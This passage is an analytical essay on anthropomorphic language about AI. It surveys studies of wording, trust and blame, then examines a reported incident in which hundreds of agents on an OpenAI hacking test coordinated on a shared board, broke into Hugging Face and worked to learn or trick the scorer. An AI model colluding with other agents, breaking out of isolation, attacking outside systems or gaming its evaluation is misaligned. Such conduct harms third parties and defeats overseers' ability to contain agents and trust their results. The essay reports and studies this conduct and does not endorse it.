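Their graph of the same data doesn't match those four percentages, which all fall outside its vertical axis of 12% to 30%. Its caption also ends the series in October 2024 and refers to abstracts with more than one anthropomorphic sentence, a stricter count that would give lower numbers. "More than one" may be a slip, because an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), has the same percentages in the text but "at least one" in the caption.

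The lower range seems more plausible. In another of their counts, which covered an archive of papers on language technology, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. The earlier version describes language technology as one of the most anthropomorphic areas of computer science, so it would be odd for 34% of abstracts across the whole field to qualify in January 2023. The text and the graph both show the share rising, but the paper isn't enough to say firmly how high it is.

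Part of the rise could also come from how the researchers counted. Suppose every sentence that mentions a model has an 8% chance of scoring above zero. An abstract with five such sentences has a 34% chance of counting as anthropomorphic (1 − 0.92⁵), and one with six has a 39% chance. If abstracts mentioned models in more sentences, the percentage would go up even if researchers described models the same way as before.

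The score isn't a count of mental words either. Ibrahim and Cheng's list of the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences includes "understand", "learn" and "hallucinate", but also "train", "prompt", "achieve" and "require". Many of these are ordinary technical terms. "We trained the model for a week" might score highly just because people train other people.

Automatic methods in general have trouble finding anthropomorphic sentences. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer*, trained a version of RoBERTa to find such sentences about language models in scientific writing. It reached an F1 score of 0.564, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of flagged sentences that are anthropomorphic with the share of anthropomorphic sentences that the system flags. If the two shares were equal, the system would miss about 44% of the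 anthropomorphic sentences, and about 44% of those it flagged would be false alarms.

### Mental verbs in the news

Aune, Baker, Mackiewicz and Smith searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries for mental verbs used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026) reports that such pairs were infrequent. The most common mental verb with "AI" was "needs", which appeared 661 times, and the most common with "ChatGPT" was "knows", at 32 times.

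Many of these uses didn't suggest a mind. "AI needs large amounts of data" is like "the car needs gas", and "AI needs to be trained" is about what people should do. A few used the word in a more human sense, such as "AI needs to understand the real world". The researchers therefore treat anthropomorphic language as a matter of degree. They also suggest that journalists may have been following guidance from the Associated Press, which discourages attributing human emotions to AI models.

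Both studies can be right, because they counted different things in different kinds of writing. Ibrahim and Cheng's test counts a whole abstract as positive if one sentence qualifies, even if that sentence contains no mental verb. The news study counted certain verbs next to "AI" or "ChatGPT". Its figure of 661 is hard to interpret without knowing how often "AI" was the subject of any verb. A search for those two names would also miss the headline "Grok apologises", and writers who avoid "ChatGPT knows" may still write "the chatbot admitted".

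Neither count measures how the words affect readers. Critics usually fear that mental words make people believe a system has a mind, that this belief makes them trust it, and that the trust makes them accept its mistakes or blame the software instead of the company. Researchers have tested several of these effects separately.

### Trust in a described product

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 954 people about invented products. Each product had two short descriptions, one that used human terms and one that avoided them. The human terms described a product as thinking, acting on its own, communicating or having biological parts such as neurons.

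Each participant saw eight pairs of products. Both products in a pair were of the same type, such as two drones or two health apps, but the researchers described one in human terms and the other without them. Participants chose which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both. The researchers varied which product got which description, so that a preference for one product wouldn't look like a preference for the wording.

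When choosing for themselves, people picked the product described in human terms 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51.0%). When choosing for better output, they picked it 50.9% of the time. Neither figure differs reliably from an even split. If we treat the choices as independent, the first has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so any overall effect on these choices was probably small.

The results for individual products varied more. In the first of the survey's two rounds, people choosing for themselves favoured the human description 57% of the time for recommender systems, but only 43% of the time for drones. With this many comparisons, a few such differences will appear by chance. The preference for human descriptions of personal assistants is harder to dismiss as chance because it was about 56% in both rounds, although the second round used a different kind of human wording.

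The choice was also a crude measure of trust. Some participants said they trusted neither product and had picked the one that could do less damage. One preferred to let AI transport goods rather than people, a reason unrelated to the wording. The experiment can show that a description made people prefer one product to another, but not that it made them trust both more. It also didn't test whether people would rely on the products, which didn't exist.

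### Responsibility for harm

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts and asked about more than trust. They edited excerpts from published articles about language models or recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. Where one version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

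Participants read seven or eight pages in one version and answered survey questions before and after. After the researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test, 718 remained in these groups. Another 97 read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which the researchers called the Doomsday texts. The researchers included this group to test whether one session of reading could change anyone's views at all.

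To measure responsibility, the researchers described harmful incidents and had participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one incident, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and he arrives to find the restaurant closed. If mental words shift blame from companies to software, people who read the anthropomorphic version should rank the AI system higher than people who read the other version do.

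Hou and colleagues compared the versions using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed results if the wording makes no difference, divided by their probability if it does. A factor of 5 means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference. When an ordinary significance test finds no effect, that doesn't show there is none, but a Bayes factor can provide evidence that the effect is absent or small.

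When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all three rankings of responsibility. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers. The wording also made no clear difference to people's views on losing control of AI, on how well safety testing works or on whether AI is good for society.

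The results for language models alone were less decisive. They favoured no effect on how people ranked the developer, were inconclusive for the user and the AI system, and weakly favoured an effect on the question about teachers. With 13 outcomes and several comparisons, one weak result is little evidence of an effect.

People who read the Doomsday texts thought worse of AI's effect on society afterwards, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also became less confident in safety testing, though they answered different questions about it before and after reading, which could account for some of that shift. The result on society is the best evidence in the study that content matters more than wording, because answers to the same question changed after the Doomsday texts but not in response to anthropomorphic wording.

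The same check weakens the finding on responsibility, because the Doomsday texts didn't shift how people ranked users or developers either. Perhaps neither kind of text affects blame, or perhaps people's rankings are hard to change with any text. An experiment with a text that does change the rankings could distinguish the two.

The researchers also tested for a feedback loop, in which people who read anthropomorphic language go on to write it. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. For the texts about language models, the Bayes factor was about 18 in favour of no difference between the versions, so reading such language in one session didn't make people use more of it.

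### Belief in a machine's mind

A description can also change what people believe about a system without changing how much they trust it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or one of three videos of under five minutes. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, based on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things and feeling tired.

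The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings for cognitive abilities rose from 4.47 to 5.00 and for emotional ones from 1.62 to 2.15, while ratings for bodily states hardly changed. The companion video had mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers excluded those five. The effect appeared again nine months later with 604 new participants.

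However, more belief in a mind did not bring more trust, which counts against the fear that people will trust a model because they see a mind in it. People who had watched the companion video rated their trust in a model's output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for those who had watched the tool video. The other two groups were in between.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues also measured whether people followed a model's answers. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Half its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that the authorities had banned diving there.

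People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. The video they had watched made almost no difference, with averages ranging from 74.4% after the tool video to 76.6% after the companion video. People who had seen the machine video were more sceptical of self-contradictory answers, agreeing with 57% of them, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. But they were no more sceptical of consistent answers, which can also be wrong.

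Using the assistant also changed people's views. Among those who watched the companion video, people who rated models' cognitive abilities after working with Theta's answers gave them 5.41, compared with 5.83 from people who rated them before using Theta. So a few minutes with a system that contradicts itself can partly undo the effect of a short video.

The findings of Chen and colleagues are compatible with those of Hou and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' companion video told viewers that language models could be social partners with intentions, whereas Hou and colleagues changed the words but kept the claims the same. Telling people that a machine has intentions seems to affect what they believe about its mind, but an occasional "thinks" in a neutral article may not.

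### How the system talks

A system's own output can also encourage people to treat it as human, as when Grok wrote "I'm sorry for any harm caused". Inie and colleagues call this anthropomorphization by design. They tested only anthropomorphization by description, in which people describe a system in human terms, as a newspaper does when it writes "Grok apologises".

There is stronger evidence that the way a system talks matters. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. A model's warmth and cognitive empathy (recognising what someone else thinks or feels) predicted how human it seemed, how much people trusted it and how close they felt to it. Competence also predicted trust, but not how human the model seemed.

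Warmth could be risky if it raises trust without improving the answers. Ibrahim and Cheng cite a 2025 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more likely to flatter users. If both effects occur in the same product, people would trust it more even though its answers were less reliable.

Editors can change how they describe a chatbot, but they can't control how it talks. Even developers might find it difficult to change that completely. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Ball interviewed, says that models use "I" because most of their training text is in the first person.

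In the Grok case, reporters misread the system's post before they wrote the anthropomorphic headlines, so the case is better evidence about the language systems produce than about how journalists describe them. But the headlines did spread the mistake to people who had never seen the post.

### Harms that researchers have argued for but not measured

Freire and colleagues list 21 concerns about anthropomorphism in five groups: effects on knowledge, emotions, human agency, moral norms, and society and its institutions. The experiments on how descriptions affect readers cover only a few of these concerns. Within a single session, they measured participants' stated trust, how they assigned blame in invented incidents, their belief in mental capacities, and their agreement with factual answers.

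Many people worry more about slow effects. Someone who reads "the AI decided" every day for years might stop asking who programmed, sold or used the system. Hou and colleagues leave this possibility open and add that even an effect too small to detect among 815 people could matter across a population. Aune also warns that some phrases may stick in readers' minds, but her study counted phrases and didn't test readers.

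Emotional dependence is another concern, particularly for children and people who are ill or isolated. Months of conversation with a warm chatbot seem more likely to cause it than an article describing one. None of the experiments on how AI is described followed people for that long, and the participants were adults answering surveys, mostly about products or questions that had little to do with their own lives.

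The Grok reports also raise a concern about accountability. Ball quotes the writer Parker Molloy, who called such framing "a gift to tech companies that would rather not answer" for their products' failures. xAI had given no real answer, and news outlets supplied one for it in their headlines. That may have taken some pressure off the company, but nobody has shown that it did.

The experiments of Hou and colleagues can't settle this, because both versions of their texts reported the same facts, whereas the Grok headlines reported an apology and repairs that didn't exist. A closer test would show one group the headline "Grok apologises" and another group a report that mentions the user's request, then ask both whether xAI had responded.

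## Describing an AI incident with and without mental words

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, with software that carries out the commands it writes. METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The scorer is the program that checks whether an agent has completed its task.

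The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used much stronger language, writing that secret AI "civilizations" had risen and fallen inside OpenAI. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) describes the reaction. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Patel's description "dangerously misleading", though he agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things". METR's sentence is a better test of mental words than Patel's, because METR chose its wording carefully and published its evidence.

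### How METR identified a motive

METR's investigators had a language model label the reasons in the chains of thought of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons. The model labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, and 89 as interested in task solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for roughly 30.

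The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. The labelling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The two leading motives are also hard to separate, because a record of another agent's attempt might show how the scorer works.

The agents' behaviour supports the claim better than the labels do. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But their instructions said they would fail if they used any method except the intended one, and the ExploitGym paper led them to expect the scorer to check. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents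 could have submitted a generated flag and passed.

METR's account corrected an earlier report in The Decoder, which said, based on OpenAI's first statement, that the agents broke in to steal solutions. If that were the main motive, keeping solutions out of reach should prevent most repeats. If METR's account is right, agents that are unsure how the scorer works would still look for information about it.

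However, "understanding" sounds more innocent than what happened. A student who wants to understand how an exam is marked may only be curious. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes that the purpose was to learn how the scorer works "in order to trick or tamper with it". METR's full report also explains this, but the quoted sentence on its own doesn't mention the purpose or OpenAI.

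### Naming the function and the people

Bender and Inie think that mental words hide a system's limits and excuse its developers. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (June 2026), they advise writers to describe what people build or use a system to do, to make people the ones who act, and to avoid metaphors of thought. They would replace "goal" with "success condition" and "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator".

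Under these rules, METR's sentence might become:

> OpenAI staff ran probabilistic, unverified software manipulators on a hacking test. The software produced commands that broke into Hugging Face's systems. It also produced text, mostly about the program that checks the success condition.

Unlike METR's sentence, this version presents OpenAI as responsible, but it gives readers little idea of what to expect from the next run. It also reduces METR's contrast between learning about the scorer and stealing answers to a description of what some text was about, and that text might have had nothing to do with the commands.

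The advice to describe what people use a system to do also fits this incident badly. "OpenAI used software to test hacking skills" is true but leaves out the break-in. "OpenAI used software to break into Hugging Face" suggests that its staff intended the break-in. Writers need a way to say that software did something nobody asked it to do, and "agent" is a short one.

Bender and Inie like the "suitably gross acronym" of their replacement for "agent", PUSM, but invite better ideas. Freire and colleagues propose "agentic tool", for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and limits. The term doesn't imply human-like intentions or moral responsibility. It fits the incident fairly well, except that the agents ignored the limits while pursuing the goal OpenAI had set.

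### Playing a part

Shanahan, who accepts the intentional stance as a turn of phrase, has also proposed, with McDonell and Reynolds, a way to keep psychological words without applying them to the model. *Role play with large language models* (2023) suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Just as Hamlet can be indecisive, the character can be frightened or deceitful without the model being either. The training text contains a vast number of characters, and the conversation so far determines which of them would fit.

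A role-play version of METR's sentence might be:

> The model played a contestant who expects the judges to disqualify him and wants to find out how they decide. The software around the model carried out the contestant's actions.

On this account, what an agent reads should strongly affect what it does next, because an agent that reads hundreds of messages about a break-in will tend to continue as one of the group. This fits METR's finding that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined it. One wrote that the attack was outside its task but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A different agent called another agent's activity malicious and did not take part.

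Researchers could show new agents a board where most messages object to the break-in, and see whether fewer join. Even if fewer did, that wouldn't prove the agents were acting out a role. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions.

Readers of the role-play version will see OpenAI's responsibility only if they ask who trained the model and set the scene. The word "playing" could also make the incident sound harmless, but Shanahan and his co-authors point out that if a system can act, it could do as much harm by playing a character who wants to survive as a person who really wants to survive could.

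The account is least informative about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results whether or not any character in human writing would have behaved as the model did. This training might better explain why the agents kept working for days on tasks they had judged impossible, but METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### Behaviour, conditions and evidence

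Another option is to write down what the agents did, under what conditions, and how anyone knows:

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, and an estimated 30–40% of the tasks had no permitted solution. Many agents ran for days, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and some found a way to exchange messages. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. A language model labelled the reasons that 100 of them wrote when they joined. It classified 97 as showing an interest in the scorer, but nobody has checked its labels closely.

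The main advantage of this version is that someone can change each condition. OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks, shorten the runs, isolate the agents properly or turn the safeguards on, then compare the results. OpenAI says the model that drove most of the incident was an internal research prototype, and METR reports that the company has since deactivated it. Outsiders would therefore have to run the comparison on other models, which might behave differently.

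It also divides responsibility more accurately. OpenAI launched the agents and failed to keep them apart, and ExploitGym's developers had accidentally included impossible tasks.

But the conditions don't explain why the agents did this rather than something else. An agent with an impossible task could have stopped or reported that the task was broken. To explain why so many sought information about the scorer, a writer has to say something about what they were trying to achieve. The description is also several times as long as METR's sentence, so it would rarely fit in a headline.

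Avoiding mental words doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) said that 1,200 agents had hacked Hugging Face. METR gives that number for the agents on the message board, and about 500 fewer joined the attack.

### Whether the words excuse the company

Fortune (2026) called human-like descriptions convenient for AI companies, because people who think of the agents as autonomous may stop holding anyone responsible for building them. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) said Patel's story distracted from the culpability of people at OpenAI.

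The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that an AI company is obviously responsible for what escapes from its training runs, whether or not the agents are like people. If a group of overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, he says, people could blame OpenAI without denying that the interns had minds.

He is right about the logic, but we would blame the interns too, and they could lose their jobs. An agent owns nothing it could lose or use to compensate anyone, so nobody bears whatever share of the blame readers give it. However, experiments that changed only the wording found little sign that readers do blame the agent.

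A writer can also keep the mental word and name the company: "OpenAI ran agents that wanted to find out how the scorer worked, and failed to stop them from breaking into Hugging Face." So Bender and Inie's advice on agency is useful even to someone who rejects their advice on metaphors of thought.

### Whether the words cause misplaced alarm

In *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human* (New York Times, 2026), Weatherby argues that much of the current fear of AI comes from a misleading way of thinking about it. He doesn't object to all anthropomorphism. He says that his dog loves him, and he might ask a chatbot "Can you make a workout plan for me?" without believing that it is alive. He is concerned about researchers who write that a model has "cheated" and so come to expect it to behave like a Shakespearean villain. He thinks this language has spread from research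 into headlines and policy.

La Nación's *Dejemos de hablar de la IA como si fuera humana*, a Spanish translation of the essay, includes his account of the Hugging Face incident. He says models wrote text that other models read and used as prompts, which is what such models do. He describes what others call secret behaviour as a failure by people at OpenAI to realise that their models could set up a message board.

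METR's findings partly support him about "secret". METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about avoiding detection by people. A reader who hears of a secret board would probably expect the reverse. The word "paranoid" in iTnews' headline, *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, is also misleading, because the agents had good reason to expect a check, although they were wrong about it.

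His argument is weaker on the alarm itself. "Software that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, though nobody had told it to" contains no mental words that matter, but it is still alarming. "Models wrote text, and other models read it" is less alarming, mainly because it omits the break-in. Rewording the report doesn't change how worried people should be, because that depends on how likely such an event is to happen again and how much damage it could do.

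In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) make a related criticism of researchers who look for concepts inside models. They accuse them of reification, which means treating an abstraction or a statistical artefact as a real thing. A "motive" that a language model has picked out of 100 transcripts could be an example. Anthropic's researchers could defend their "Texas" label because swapping the features behind it changed Claude's reply, but METR has no equivalent test for the motive.

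### Adding descriptions that aren't human

Ibrahim and Cheng would keep the human analogy but rely on it less heavily. They credit it with advances such as chain-of-thought prompting, and ask researchers to also develop approaches that aren't based on it. They identify five assumptions the analogy encourages, at stages from training to everyday use.

Human-like methods may not be the best way to train a model. Word-like tokens, for example, make models sensitive to spelling mistakes and represent some languages less efficiently than others. A model can instead read raw bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store text. Similarly, most reasoning models work through a problem in words, but researchers have built one that feeds its internal activity into its next step without turning it into a token.

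That second alternative would have made this incident much harder to investigate. METR could suggest a motive only because the agents wrote their reasons in something close to English. Chains of thought can be unreliable reports, but without them investigators would have learned much less from the 1,300 long transcripts.

Another assumption is that when a model behaves as a person might, we should ascribe intentions to it and judge it as we would that person. Calling its behaviour "deception", for example, implies that the model meant to mislead and that it did wrong. Ibrahim and Cheng suggest withholding both judgements and treating the behaviour as a simulation rather than a sign of an internal state, which is close to the role-play account.

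METR already comes close to combining descriptions with and without mental words. The Decoder reports that, in calling for investigations of such incidents, METR wants to know what "motives" drove an agent and how training and deployment produced them. Used this way, "motives" refers to something that still needs an explanation.

### Literal minds and the opposite mistake

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that systems like ChatGPT literally have beliefs, desires and intentions. They leave consciousness aside. They start with everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question, and apply connections that we accept for people: someone who answers a question normally knows something, someone who knows something believes it, and someone who acts has an intention. They reject the reply that a model "just" predicts tokens, because a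 true description of the machinery doesn't show that the system lacks a mind.

On their view, METR's sentence needs no rewriting, because the agents asked each other questions, assigned work and vetoed proposals, and all of this is evidence of beliefs and intentions. Bender and Inie would reject the first step of this argument, because they deny that a system ever answers a question. The two sides therefore disagree about whether "it answered" is an observation or a metaphor.

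Cappelen and Dever also compare language models with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They say the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with a current model. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even a lasting impression might be a stronger version of the same illusion.

Mental capacities are also less dependably connected in models than in people. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and then fail to use it. Cappelen and Dever answer that people fail in such ways too, and that something can make mistakes and still be a thinker. That reply may save the claim that models have beliefs, but such failures still make each belief a poorer guide to what the model will do.

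Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of the opposite mistake in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024). People sometimes deny that a model has an ability because it does the task differently from a person. For example, it would be a mistake to say that Claude can't add because it doesn't carry the 1. People also sometimes take a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when the test itself caused the failure, as when Apple's researchers set River Crossing puzzles that had no solution.

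ExploitGym's scores could lead to the same mistake. Failing a task with no permitted solution shows nothing about how well an agent can hack, so a careless reader would underestimate the agents, which has bad consequences. If Weatherby is right that OpenAI's staff didn't realise their models could build a message board, the company expected too little of its software, though nobody has shown that its choice of words contributed to that.

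### What goal language predicts

The best argument for keeping mental words is that "wants" and "believes" may predict an agent's behaviour better than any other description of similar length. The table applies four short descriptions to the agents that had obtained a flag by cheating or were helping others use one.

| Description | What it leads us to expect | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| They produce whatever earns the score | They submit the flag and stop | Days of work on making the flag look legitimate |
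| They want to pass, and believe the scorer checks how they got the flag | They disguise how they got it, and hide any written sign of cheating | Much work on the disguise, but no apparent interest in altering their chains of thought |
| Each wants to pass its own task | None risks its own result for the others | Some ran experiments that could make them fail |
| They have gone rogue | They hide from people | Frequent reasoning about automated checks, but very little about people |

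The first description is accurate about OpenAI's scorer but leads to the wrong prediction. The agents' behaviour makes sense only as a response to a check that didn't exist. "Believes" is the ordinary word for this, because people also act on what they take to be true.

A description without the word "believe" can make the same prediction if it is long enough. One could write that agents whose text described a check of the record then took steps that would have helped them pass it. But this still describes a belief, and it is less convenient. A reader told that "they believe the scorer reads the record" can work out what the agents would do about a new kind of evidence, while the longer description needs a separate sentence for each kind.

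The goal of hiding their cheating explains the agents' chains of thought less well. A person who wanted to hide her cheating from someone reading her notes would be unlikely to leave "we could fake this" in them. METR suggests that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on chains of thought may have left the agents unconcerned about who read them. If so, that policy explains why they left such remarks in view.

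The experiments that put an agent's own result at risk are harder to interpret. Many of the volunteers had less to lose, because they had little time left or had already seen a flag and expected to be disqualified for it. Others seem to have given up a real chance at a good result. We can explain their choice by assuming they also wanted to help the group, and some agents did write that they wanted to help their "peers". But if we add a new goal whenever a prediction fails, we can explain any behavior after the fact without being able to predict it.

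All these comparisons also rely on hindsight, since METR worked out the goals after reading what the agents had done. A fairer test would begin with written predictions. Researchers could give new agents the same tasks and tell half of them, truthfully, that the scorer looks only at the flag. If the agents want to pass and believe what they are told, that half should stop working on disguises and submit the flag. If they keep building disguises, "believes" was the wrong word, and a habit from training or the influence of the board would be a better explanation.
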